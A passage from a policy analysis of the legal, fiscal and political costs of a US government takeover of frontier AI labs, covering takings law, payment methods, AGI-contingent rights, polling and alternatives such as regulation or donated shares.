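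### From the takeover law to a court award

In 1888, Congress decided to buy a lock and dam on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania from a private company that charged boats to use it. It offered at most $161,733.13. If the company refused, the government was to take the property through the courts, which were to ignore the company's right to collect tolls when setting the price. A trial court awarded $209,000 on that basis, while the company said the lock and dam were worth at least $450,000 with the tolls.

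In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for a company's right to collect tolls as well as for the lock and dam it took. Congress could decide what property the public needed, but the amount of compensation and the rule for calculating it were "a judicial, and not a legislative, question". Congress could not make courts ignore the tolls, so it also could not order them to ignore the chance of AGI when they value a lab.

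Owners who think the price is too low usually have to let the takeover go ahead and sue for more. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), in which a Pennsylvania township told a farm owner to let the public visit a small graveyard on her land. The Court let her take her compensation claim straight to federal court, but said that courts have no reason to stop a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get compensation afterwards. Congress can require owners to try arbitration or another procedure before suing the federal government, as it did in the pesticide law that Monsanto challenged.

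This rule protects only takings that the law authorizes. In 1952, the Supreme Court upheld an order stopping President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not given him the power to seize them. A court could also stop a president who took over a lab without a clear statute.

Investors suing for more money would rely on the Tucker Act of 1887, which lets people sue the United States for compensation. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury. A class action in that court covers only people who sign up for it, so a small investor who did nothing could miss an increase that Amazon or Google had won. A takeover law could prevent this by promising every shareholder the price the court finally sets.

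### Whether the Judgment Fund could pay

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay anyone without an appropriation from Congress, even someone who has won in court. Congress used to vote money for court judgments each year, and it almost always paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025) cites a 1933 study that found only 15 unpaid judgments in 70 years. Since 1956, a standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund has paid most judgments automatically.

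The Judgment Fund has no dollar limit, so in principle it could pay for a whole AI lab. The U.S. Code's *31 USC 1304* appropriates the "necessary amounts" if no other law already supplies the money. But Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* puts the fund's total payments from 2008 to 2025 at about $60 billion, with a peak of $14.2 billion in 2020. The illustrative lab would cost 15 times that total. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Treasury's claims system accepts at most $99,999,999.99 per entry, so officials would have to split the award into 9,201 entries.

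A planned takeover probably could not rely on the fund anyway. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, has concluded that the fund cannot be used to pay for land the government deliberately acquires. It can be used when owners sue because some other government action has taken their land. If the same distinction applies to shares, Congress would have to appropriate money for the basic price of a lab. The fund might cover any increase a court ordered later, or an award to owners who proved that a set of restrictions amounted to a taking.

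An administration that wanted to avoid a vote in Congress might try to present a purchase as a lawsuit settlement, which the fund can also pay. In 2026, the Trump administration used the fund for agreements worth about $1.9 billion to buy out four companies' offshore wind leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense questions whether these payments qualify, because the fund covers only actual or imminent litigation and nobody had filed a lawsuit. Buying a lab this way would cost hundreds of times as much and raise the same objection.

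The debt limit is a more immediate obstacle, because the fund lets the Treasury spend but not borrow beyond the limit. The limit is $41.1 trillion, and the government will probably reach it in February or March 2027 (Rainey 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). Debt counting toward the limit had reached $40.62 trillion and was growing by about $8 billion a day, according to a December 1 report (Pringle 2026, *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*). That left room to borrow about $0.48 trillion, roughly half the price of the illustrative lab. Realistically, Congress would have to vote on a purchase of this size, if only to raise the debt limit.

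Congress could also forbid the fund to pay. After the Civil War, it barred payment of certain claims by people who had supported the rebellion, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban. But if Congress took a lab and then blocked payment, the owners would have a much better case for an order stopping the takeover, because they would have no way to get compensation later.

### Courts, tribunals and negotiation

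Congress could let the Court of Federal Claims set the price, set up a special tribunal, send the dispute to arbitrators or try to negotiate a price with the owners. None of these methods has reliably been both quick and final.

| Method | Example | Start of the taking or dispute | Price settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuit | Pewee's coal mine | 1943 | 1951 |
| Special court | Penn Central's railroad property | April 1976 | November 1980, by agreement |
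| Appointed valuer, then a tribunal | Northern Rock | February 2008 | 2011 |
| Arbitration under a takeover law | Grand Trunk Railway | 1919 | 1921, with an appeal until July 1922 |
| Arbitration under a treaty | Tethyan's copper and gold mine | 2011 | 2019 |
| Deal arranged by officials | Credit Suisse | March 2023 | Within a weekend, but shareholders sued |

A special tribunal can hear every claim together, hire its own experts and read the labs' confidential contracts. Its weakness is that the government doing the taking also designs it. When Congress created the Special Court for the bankrupt railroads, it let a panel of federal judges choose the members, which made the court harder to accuse of bias. The choice of members can matter a great deal. In the Grand Trunk arbitration, each side named one arbitrator, so the chairman's vote decided whether the shares were worth anything.

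A government can limit the public's risk by fixing the total price before investors divide it, as Britain did when it nationalized coal. In 1946, a tribunal set about £164.7 million for the whole industry. The state took over the mines in January 1947, and valuation boards then divided the money among the owners. A similar tribunal could fix one price for OpenAI, so the government would know what it had to pay before investors argued over their preferences and revenue rights. Under American law, though, owners could still ask a court for more if the total was too low.

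Negotiation is the fastest method, but the owners of a lab that the government urgently needs can hold out for a high price. The government could instead offer every shareholder a fixed price in return for giving up the right to sue, and take the remaining shares by law. If the holders of 90 percent of the illustrative lab accepted, only about $92 billion of shares would still be open to dispute. Paying those who accepted a 5 percent premium would cost about $41 billion. The premium would be worth paying if the government thought a court might raise the price by a tenth, but wasted if its first offer was already generous.

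#### Interest while owners wait

A government that takes a lab now and pays years later owes interest as part of just compensation. When the federal government takes land, a statute ties the interest rate to the yield on one-year Treasury securities. In other cases, the judge may have to choose the rate. If the illustrative lab's owners waited five years, interest would add about $0.25 trillion at 5 percent, or about $0.43 trillion at the 8 percent Congress chose for Conrail's certificates.

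For owners waiting to be paid by the US Treasury, interest close to the Treasury's own borrowing rate is fairer than the 15 percent they might ask for. The valuation assumed investors wanted a 15 percent return, and five years at that rate would double the bill to $1.85 trillion. But investors want that much partly because the lab may fail, and the government bears that risk after the takeover.

The government can reduce the interest by paying early. In land cases, it can deposit its own estimate with a court and take ownership immediately. It then owes interest only on any extra amount the court awards. If it deposited $0.80 trillion for the illustrative lab and the final price was $0.92 trillion, it would owe the owners about $6 billion a year in interest instead of $46 billion. The Treasury would save little overall, because it would have to borrow the deposit. The owners would benefit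 more, since they could reinvest most of their money immediately. The deposit should still be cautious, because overpayments can be hard to recover. In *Miller*, the government had to recover one from three landowners, but recovering one from every public shareholder in Anthropic would be close to impossible.

### The cost next to the federal budget

The federal government spent $7.40 trillion and collected $5.40 trillion in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) estimates that debt held by the public reached $32.3 trillion, about the size of the whole economy. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 4.979 percent on December 1, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall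 Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026), which the table rounds to 5 percent. The table values Anthropic at its headline value on December 3 and OpenAI at its asking price. The last row also assumes that the AI units of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are each worth as much as the illustrative lab, but this is only a guess.

| Purchase | Price | Compared with a year's spending | Compared with the debt | Interest per year |
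|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative lab | $0.92 trillion | 12% | 3% | $46 billion |
| Anthropic | $2.18 trillion | 29% | 7% | $109 billion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.43 trillion | 46% | 11% | $172 billion |
| All five leading developers | $6.19 trillion | 84% | 19% | $310 billion |

The Congressional Budget Office put interest on the public debt at $1.14 trillion in 2026, according to Pringle (2026), *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*. Borrowing to buy the illustrative lab would raise that by 4 percent, and borrowing to buy all five developers would raise it by 27 percent. The larger purchase would also raise the debt to about 119 percent of the economy. In February, the budget office had expected the debt to reach 120 percent in 2036, so the purchase would bring roughly ten years of projected increases at once. Heavy borrowing might also raise interest rates on the government's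 other new debt.

These figures leave out the asset the government would receive. If it pays a fair price, that asset would initially be worth as much as the new debt, but taxpayers would then carry the risk. With interest at 5 percent, the $0.92 trillion borrowed for the illustrative lab would grow to $1.17 trillion in five years. The government would then be about $8.8 trillion ahead in the top outcome and $0.8 trillion ahead in the middle one, but about $1.1 trillion behind in the bottom one, which is as likely as the other two combined.

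On average, the government would gain about $0.68 trillion, because it can borrow at 5 percent to buy an asset on which investors expect to earn 15 percent. But taxpayers would have to cover any loss, which is why the government can borrow so cheaply. The calculation also assumes that a state lab would be worth as much as a private one. If its best researchers left, or the government gave its models away, the public might benefit but the lab would not earn enough to repay the debt.

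### Cash, bonds and instalments

To pay in cash, the Treasury would sell bonds to investors and give the proceeds to the lab's owners. It could instead give the owners the bonds directly and would not need to find buyers. The debt would rise by the same amount either way.

Britain paid for many of its nationalizations in the 1940s with bonds. In 1946, Bank of England stockholders received £400 of 3 percent government bonds for each £100 of stock. That stock had been paying £12 a year, so their income stayed the same. In 1948, railway shareholders received 3 percent bonds that the state would repay between 1978 and 1988. The state set the amounts of these bonds using earlier stock market prices.

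The railway bonds turned out badly for people who kept them. By the late 1950s, long-term British interest rates were around 5 percent, and at that rate a £100 bond due in 1988 was worth about £69. Holders who waited until 1988 received their £100, but consumer prices had risen more than tenfold since 1948, and the interest was far too low to make up for that.

The US government could not save money by paying a lab's owners in low-interest bonds. If market rates were 5 percent and the government paid in 30-year bonds with 3 percent interest, a court could value each $100 of bonds at $69 and order the government to pay the other $31. Bonds that paid the market rate and that owners could sell immediately would be almost as good as cash, although the price could fall if many owners sold at once. Inflation-protected bonds would spare long-term holders the loss that Britain's railway investors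 suffered.

Instalments are similar to a bond that the owner cannot sell. Ten yearly payments of $92 billion add up to $0.92 trillion, but at a 5 percent interest rate they are worth only $0.71 trillion today if the first arrives in a year. For the payments to be worth the full $0.92 trillion today, each would have to be about $119 billion. Instalments would spread the cash payments over a decade, but a later Congress might refuse to make them. Owners would want a guarantee as firm as the one behind Treasury bonds, and if the government gave one, it might as well pay them in Treasury bonds.

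### Leaving the owners some shares

The government could also buy only a controlling stake. If it took 60 percent of the illustrative lab, it would pay about $0.55 trillion and leave the owners with shares worth about $0.37 trillion. A valuation error would then do less damage. If the lab was really worth $1.41 trillion, the owners would lose $0.49 trillion by selling all their shares for $0.92 trillion, but about $0.29 trillion by selling 60 percent at the same price per share.

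Keeping shares would also leave the owners a stake in AGI, which cash could not replace if the government took every leading lab.

But the value of those shares would depend on what the government did with its control. If investors expected the government to make the company sell AI services to federal agencies below cost, the owners' 40 percent might lose a quarter of its value, or about $90 billion, and the owners could ask for that amount in cash. As in a forced merger, they would probably want a veto over such dealings and the freedom to sell their shares.

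### A payment that depends on AGI

A contingent value right pays out only if a stated event occurs. It could split the illustrative lab's price into a part both sides can roughly agree on and a part that depends on AGI. The government would pay about $0.42 trillion now for the middle and bottom outcomes. The owners would also receive a right to the $10 trillion in the top outcome, which is worth about $0.50 trillion today if that outcome has a 10 percent chance.

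With this arrangement, the two sides don't have to agree on how likely AGI is. A government expert who thinks the chance is 5 percent would expect the right to cost half as much, and an owner who thinks it is 20 percent would value it at twice as much, but both could sign the same contract. If the added probability of AGI is taken from the bottom outcome, their estimates of the cash part would differ by less than $10 billion. Interest on the smaller cash payment would be about $21 billion a year instead of $46 billion. The payment would also have fit under the debt limit on December 1, though only for about another week.

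The trouble is that a right to the whole $10 trillion would give the owners everything the state gained from reaching AGI. If the government used AGI for defense or gave its benefits away, it might owe more than a year's federal spending without having earned the money to pay. A cap would limit that risk, but it would also reduce what the owners receive:

| Offer | Cash now | Value of the right today | Total |
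|---|---|---|---|
| All cash | $0.92 trillion | None | $0.92 trillion |
| Cash and an uncapped right | $0.42 trillion | $0.50 trillion | $0.92 trillion |
| Cash and a right capped at $3 trillion | $0.42 trillion | $0.15 trillion | $0.57 trillion |

#### Who would decide that AGI had arrived

Simpler conditions have already led to disputes in private deals. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders an extra $9 a share if regulators approved three drugs by certain dates. Regulators approved one in February 2021, about five weeks after its deadline, so the shareholders got nothing. Investors sued, accusing the company of stalling.

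A government would have even more control over the outcome. It would run the lab, owe the money and possibly choose the people who decided whether the lab had reached AGI. With a $3 trillion cap, a decision that the lab had reached AGI would cost the government about 40 percent of a year's spending. The government might have good safety reasons to delay a powerful model, and holders of the rights could not easily tell caution from an attempt to avoid paying. The rights could also encourage haste in a project meant to be careful, because researchers who held them would become rich only if the lab reached AGI before the deadline.

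An independent panel would be better than a government official. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Before anyone had tested that arrangement, the companies agreed on new terms that no longer tied the revenue share to AGI. A panel would still need a more exact definition than "most intellectual work", one that specifies how many kinds of work count, how reliable the AI must be and how much it may cost to run.

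Basing the right on the lab's value would be simpler. For instance, it could pay out if independent appraisers found after five years that the lab was worth more than $5 trillion. This test fits the example better than a test of what the AI can do, because the top outcome in the example is an amount of money. But a state lab could have AGI and earn very little from it. The appraisers could be required to value the lab as if a private owner were running it for profit, and they could compare it with any labs still on the stock market. If the government had taken all the labs, there would be no market prices to compare.

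#### Whether a court would accept the cap

A court would probably allow a cap, but it would compare the estimated value of the whole offer on the day of the taking with the value of the lab. Like Conrail's securities or the raisin growers' claim on future proceeds, the right could probably count toward the compensation. In the example, though, the cap leaves the owners about $0.35 trillion short, and they could ask for that amount in cash.

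That would also make experts argue in court again about the probability of AGI, which the right was supposed to avoid. If the chance of the top outcome were 20 percent, the $7 trillion above the cap would be worth about $0.70 trillion today, twice as much as at 10 percent. If investors could trade the rights, the market price would help, but it would reflect only what people would pay for the first $3 trillion.

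Congress could let each owner choose between full payment in cash and a smaller payment with a capped right. Nobody could then complain of being forced to accept the cap. But with $0.42 trillion in cash and a $3 trillion cap, the capped offer would appeal only to owners who thought the chance of the top outcome was more than one in three. To make the two offers equal in value to owners who put that chance at 10 percent, the government would have to raise the cash in the capped offer to about $0.77 trillion. The government would then save only about $0.15 trillion at the start, in return for a promise that might cost $3 trillion later.

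## How the cost of compensation affects whether a takeover can pass

The high cost of buying the leading AI companies would not necessarily make a takeover politically impossible, because Congress has passed spending on a similar scale in emergencies. In October 2008 it authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and in March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate approved 96–0.

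| Measure or purchase | Amount | Compared with the US economy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Financial rescue, 2008 | $0.70 trillion | 5% |
| Pandemic relief, 2020 | $2.2 trillion | 10% |
| The illustrative lab | $0.92 trillion | 3% |
| Anthropic | $2.18 trillion | 7% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.43 trillion | 11% |
| All five leading developers | $6.19 trillion | 19% |

The price alone therefore doesn't rule out buying one lab, or perhaps two. Buying all five would cost about twice as much, relative to the economy, as the 2020 law. The 2008 and 2020 laws also responded to crises that voters could see. Even then, the House rejected the first version of the 2008 rescue and passed a revised one four days later, after share prices had plunged.

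Budget rules could make a purchase look cheaper than the price paid. The 2008 law required officials to record the rescue's expected losses, adjusted for risk, instead of everything the Treasury paid out. The Congressional Budget Office later put the net cost at about $31 billion, because the government recovered most of the money. If the government paid $0.92 trillion for the illustrative lab and the lab was worth 40 percent less under state ownership, the same method would record a cost of $0.37 trillion, although the Treasury would still have to borrow the full price.

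### Who would gain and lose

Suppose technology companies own 30 percent of the illustrative lab, founders and staff 30 percent, pension and index funds 15 percent, and other investors 25 percent. The table shows what each group would lose. In an ordinary taking, the government has to pay in full. Losses might be closer to those in the other columns if the government imposed an equity tax that survived in court, regulated the lab strictly, or bought it after a crash.

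| Group | Full payment | Half payment | No payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Nothing | $138 billion | $276 billion |
| Founders and staff | Nothing | $138 billion | $276 billion |
| Pension and index funds | Nothing | $69 billion | $138 billion |
| Other investors | Nothing | $115 billion | $230 billion |
| Taxpayers | Borrow $920 billion and get a lab worth the same | Borrow $460 billion | Borrow nothing |

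Full payment would add about $6,800 of debt per American household. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, so opponents could describe the purchase as public borrowing to pay the rich. The owners would only be exchanging one asset for another of equal value, but that is harder to explain in a campaign.

Paying owners less would make them more determined to oppose a takeover. Owners facing a loss of $920 billion could spend 1 percent of that, or $9.2 billion, trying to stop the bill, which is more than half of all spending on the 2024 federal elections. Full payment would weaken their motive but not remove it, because founders would still lose control of their companies and cloud companies might lose a large customer.

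Paying only half the share price would be especially hard on recently hired staff. Someone with an option to buy a share for $80 has a gain of about $41 when the share trades at $121. If the government paid $60.50 per share, the option would be worth nothing.

Each pension saver would lose much less. Someone with $200,000 in a fund that had put 1 percent of its money into the lab would lose $2,000 if the government paid nothing. But there are millions of such savers, and opponents of a takeover would probably talk about them more than about the founders. Anthropic's listing has strengthened the opponents' case, since index funds are starting to buy its shares. The same funds own Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so savers would also bear some of those companies' losses.

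### What the polls asked

The best-known poll suggests that a transfer of shares would be popular. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults from June 18 to 29. The company randomly gave respondents one of two versions of a question about moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, only one of which named Senator Sanders. Support was 69 percent without his name and 64 percent with it. Among Republicans, it was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it. The version that didn't name him had the support of 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents.

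The drop from 69 to 64 percent may be due to chance. The survey's margin of error was 2.8 points, but only about half the sample got each version, so the margin on the difference between them is about 5.6 points.

Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* gives the wording of the poll question that named Sanders. Pollsters told respondents that Sanders had proposed a law to "require" AI companies to hand half of their shares to a publicly owned fund, and asked whether they supported or opposed it. The question did not mention payment to the owners, the cost to taxpayers or the risk to pension funds. Respondents could reasonably have assumed that the shares would be free, as they would be under the bill. The poll is therefore little evidence that Americans would support buying the shares.

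TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* says that redistribution usually polls better in the abstract than in detail. It also suggests that people answer differently when asked whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock than when asked about the trade-offs. The poll question used the milder word "require", though.

No published poll appears to cover Americans' views on the government buying AI companies at market value. The closest is an August 2025 survey about Intel, in which 43 percent favored the government receiving a tenth of the company in exchange for about $9 billion in grants and 38 percent opposed it (Napolitan News Service 2025). Support for the general idea was lower, with 23 percent saying it was appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company and 56 percent saying it was not.

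Other surveys also suggest that support depends on how government ownership is described. A different poll that month found 62 percent support for government stakes in firms that were part of national security and received taxpayer support (The Washington Times, 2025). But in a July 2026 CNBC poll, only 19 percent thought it appropriate for the government to own parts of companies, while 49 percent did not and 32 percent were undecided (Opinion Today, 2026).

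The word "nationalize" can itself lower support for a takeover. During the 2009 banking crisis, Gallup asked half of its respondents about the government "temporarily taking over" failing banks and the other half about "temporarily nationalizing" them. More than half supported the policy when it was called taking over, but fewer than four in ten supported the same policy when it was called nationalizing. A useful poll on AI would describe the takeover in neutral words, give the price, and randomly vary whether the owners would receive full payment, half or nothing.

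### Donated shares

A voluntary transfer would avoid the cost of compensation. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) traces Sam Altman's interest in public ownership to a 2021 essay. He proposed that companies above a certain size contribute shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year to a fund, which would distribute cash and stock to every adult citizen. After ten years, the public would own more than a fifth of each contributing company.

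Altman presented a smaller version of the idea to Donald Trump in early 2025 and discussed it with senior officials again in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). On June 5, Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and that he had spoken to all of them. Anthropic was reportedly surprised. A person close to the company said it was not discussing a stake with the administration (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*).

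By July 2, the proposal had become more specific. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a plan under which leading AI companies would each put 5 percent of their shares into one government fund modeled on Alaska's state oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The talks were at an early stage, other companies' support was uncertain, and the plan would probably have needed an act of Congress.

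The talks do not appear to have produced an agreement by early December. On November 1, an article in the conservative magazine The New American still described Trump as considering stakes (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*).

A 5 percent stake would not give the public much money at first. If all five leading developers took part and were together worth $6.19 trillion, the fund would hold about $310 billion. Paying out 4 percent of that a year would give each American about $36. The fund would have to sell shares to make some of the payments, because the independent labs do not pay dividends.

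If OpenAI gave up 5 percent of its equity, existing shareholders would bear the cost. Microsoft would lose about $10 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI might still consider that a good price for protection. For owners who feared a tax that would take half the company, giving up 5 percent would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that tax by more than about ten percentage points. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

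The government would get little control in return. Nolan quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, pointing out that nobody has settled whether the fund would vote its shares or who would sit on its board. The government would still need another law to combine the labs or stop a training run.

### What the new Congress may take up

Sanders's bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, which improves the prospects for some kind of public stake. Schatz's *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* (2026) reports that former Biden administration officials and other progressives want the party to explore stakes with more safeguards than Trump's. After the election, *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among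 Democrats* (International Business Times, 2026) also found some Democrats interested, though others questioned how Trump had negotiated his deals and which companies benefited.

That interest seems to be in small stakes and sharing wealth, not in buying labs. Senator Ed Markey's AI agenda lists "sharing the AI wealth" as one of its six priorities, according to TNW. A bill authorizing a fund to accept donated shares would be easier to pass than one spending a trillion dollars, partly because members of both parties could support it for different reasons.

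A purchase would also face procedural obstacles. Most bills effectively need 60 votes in the Senate. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority. One of these might include money for buying shares, but probably not detailed rules for running a state lab. Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house.

### Objections that payment would not answer

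Many opponents would object to a state-owned lab even if its former owners were content with the price. Ma reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a "central government AI" could be used to conduct mass surveillance, rewrite history and make people's benefits depend on approved behavior. He thought conservatives should fear this more than a central bank digital currency. Sacks partly blamed AI executives for the public's mood, because they had talked about the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits.

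His warning is a serious argument against giving a president direct control of a leading lab, but it applies much less to a fund that owns 5 percent and cannot vote. A government that wanted full control could reduce the danger by protecting the lab's management from political dismissal and letting independent inspectors examine its models, but a later government might remove those protections.

Huddleston and DeHaven, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, add that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's own shares. Officials might also favor the state's company when awarding contracts, or use their position to obtain user data. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises a similar worry, though it does not oppose taking stock outright. It argues that public ownership would tie the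 public interest to the companies' profits and valuations. A $310 billion fund that paid dividends to voters would give politicians reason to keep AI share prices high, even when safety required slower development.

Other critics worry about competition. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserved support, whereas competition reveals which work. He rejects outright ownership and small stakes alike, preferring broad taxes or general regulations. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies, although US antitrust law normally bars one person from being a director of two competitors.

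This objection is strong against a plan meant to produce better and cheaper products, but weaker against one meant to slow a dangerous race, because reducing competition would be part of the goal. Some evidence also suggests that state ownership can hurt the companies themselves. The Cato Institute cites a survey in which a large majority of leading finance economists took that view, though the question was about government stakes in general, not AI labs.

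### Regulation and public competition

The cost of compensation gives officials a reason to regulate a lab instead of buying it. In the earlier example, a ban on large training runs reduced a lab's value from $1,000 billion to $300 billion. Investors would bear that loss, and it would not appear in the federal budget. Buying the lab before the ban, when investors put the chance of a ban at one in four, would cost the Treasury $825 billion. Economists use the term "fiscal illusion" for a government's tendency to ignore costs it does not have to pay itself.

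Regulation is also more popular. In Verasight's June survey, 81 percent of respondents, and 80 percent of Republicans, said the government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system. A separate poll in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose as many as they liked from seven policies, which did not include buying the companies. The most popular, at 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend. Only 8.7 percent wanted the government to do nothing.

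A licence requirement can stop a lab from releasing a model, but it might not make the lab's researchers work on safety or share their methods with another lab. If those were the government's main aims, it could fail to achieve them by choosing regulation because it was cheap.

A government can also use the threat of public competition to negotiate a lower price. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency created in 1933, built dams and sold cheap electricity. The federal government also gave cities loans and grants to build their own local networks. Tennessee Electric Power, a private company, saw that it might lose its customers to public suppliers. It and other companies sued, but in January 1939 the Supreme Court held in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. TVA* that they had no legal right to be free from competition and could not bring the case.

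That August, the TVA and local public bodies bought the company's electricity business for about $78.6 million, less than $2 billion in today's money. Wendell Willkie, who ran its parent company, had negotiated for years for a better price. The owners agreed to the sale, so no court had to decide what the business was worth. They were also bargaining with a buyer that was already taking their market.

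A government might try the same with AI by opening a public lab and offering its models cheaply. Suppose investors expected this to reduce the illustrative lab's value from $0.92 trillion to $0.60 trillion. The owners would be better off accepting any offer above $0.60 trillion. But if they refused and the government seized their lab, they could argue under *Reynolds* that a court should ignore the fall in value because the public lab had been part of the takeover plan.

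The government's threat to compete would also have to be believable. Electricity from a public dam is as good as that from a private power plant, but a public model a year behind the frontier might take few customers from Anthropic. The government would need researchers and chips before it could negotiate as the TVA did, and once it had them, it might not need to buy the lab.

### Waiting for a collapse

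A takeover would cost least after investors had lost confidence in the companies. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued that investors might lose confidence because new models lose their value within months, the leading models are similar, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly less capable. If the market rejected OpenAI and Anthropic, they wrote, Congress should turn the companies' research into something like the national laboratories. Local or regional public utilities could run the data centers under strict price rules.

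Under the paper's plan, employees would receive civil service pay, and executives and investors would get no "golden parachute". The paper points out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, and that Congress oversees about $200 billion of research and development.

Several readers of Schneier's blog replied that the public would be paying for the investors' mistakes, and that private buyers could buy the useful parts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports a similar criticism that government stakes in loss-making labs would be a disguised bailout.

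Whether buying a failing lab rescues its investors depends largely on how the government does it. Suppose the lab's business is worth $100 billion and it owes lenders and suppliers $150 billion, so its shares should be worth almost nothing. If the government takes over the company and pays all its debts, the creditors receive $50 billion more than the business is worth. If the government lets the company enter bankruptcy and then buys the business for $100 billion, the creditors share that amount and the shareholders get nothing.

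During the financial crisis, US government rescues left some private parties fully paid and others with nothing. After AIG's rescue, banks that had bought its protection against losses on mortgage investments received full value. General Motors sold its main business through bankruptcy in 2009 to a new company largely owned by the US government. The old shareholders got nothing, and the government still lost roughly $11 billion on its investment.

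The second method would be better for taxpayers if a lab failed, but it would be hard to carry out in a panic. Researchers could leave within days, and hospitals or banks using the lab's models would want uninterrupted service. To keep the computers running, officials might promise to honor every contract. If the lab had commitments as large as Anthropic's $895 billion, that promise could mainly rescue the cloud companies that had sold it computing power. A law written before a crisis could let the government keep a lab running for a few months and pay suppliers only for that period.

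Waiting would not reliably save money either. The illustrative lab has an even chance of being worth only $0.1 trillion in five years, but its average value across possible outcomes is $1.85 trillion. If the lab developed AGI, a government that planned to buy only after a collapse would never own it. Waiting may therefore defeat the purpose of nationalization if that purpose is to control very powerful AI.

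### What a promise of payment does to investment

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed deciding when to pay compensation by comparing two costs. Settlement costs are the time and money needed to identify the losers and agree on payments. Demoralization costs are the harm from leaving people uncompensated, including the distress of those who lose property and the investment that others abandon because they fear being next. The government should pay when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs. If a project's public gain is smaller than both costs, the government should drop it.

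The compensation itself is not a settlement cost, because it moves money from taxpayers to owners without using it up. Under Michelman's test, the $0.92 trillion price is therefore no reason to refuse payment. Lawyers and appraisers for the illustrative lab might cost a few billion dollars. If a seizure without compensation made investors fear more seizures and a $70 trillion stock market fell by 1 percent as a result, the loss would be $700 billion. The case for paying is therefore strong when the government seizes a few valuable companies. It is less clear for a safety rule that slightly reduces the value of thousands of businesses, because settling every claim would be expensive and few owners would feel singled out.

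Later economists pointed out that full payment can encourage wasteful investment. In *The Taking of Land: When Should Compensation Be Paid?* (1984), Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro considered an owner deciding whether to build on land that the government might need. If the government takes the land, the building is wasted. An owner who expects full payment for the building will ignore that risk and may build too much. Kaplow extended the argument to changes in government policy more broadly in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He compared compensation to free insurance against these changes, which makes people less careful about investing in things a new policy may make useless.

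An AI lab could face a similar choice. Suppose it is considering a $100 billion data center that will be worth $120 billion if the lab stays private, and there is a 30 percent chance of a takeover. After a takeover, the state might stop training large models, which would leave the data center worth only $20 billion for other uses, or it might continue training and get the full $120 billion.

| The state's plan after a takeover | Average value of the data center | Owners who expect full payment | Owners who expect no payment |
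|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training large models | $90 billion | Expect $120 billion, so they build | Expect $84 billion, so they don't |
| Continue training | $120 billion | Expect $120 billion, so they build | Expect $84 billion, so they don't |

In the first case, building wastes $10 billion on average, so promising full payment causes overinvestment. In the second, building gains $20 billion on average, but the fear of receiving nothing prevents it. The case against full payment is therefore much stronger if the government intends to shut down or slow AI development than if it wants to use the data centers itself.

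The problem also depends on how likely a takeover is. With a 2 percent chance, the average value in the first case is $118 billion, so owners who expected $120 billion would overestimate it by only $2 billion. Overinvestment would become a bigger concern once a takeover bill looked likely to pass and labs could still spend heavily at the government's expense. Congress could reduce overinvestment by fixing the price at an early date and adding only the cost of later projects that officials had approved. But if approval were too slow, labs would stop making useful investments while they waited.

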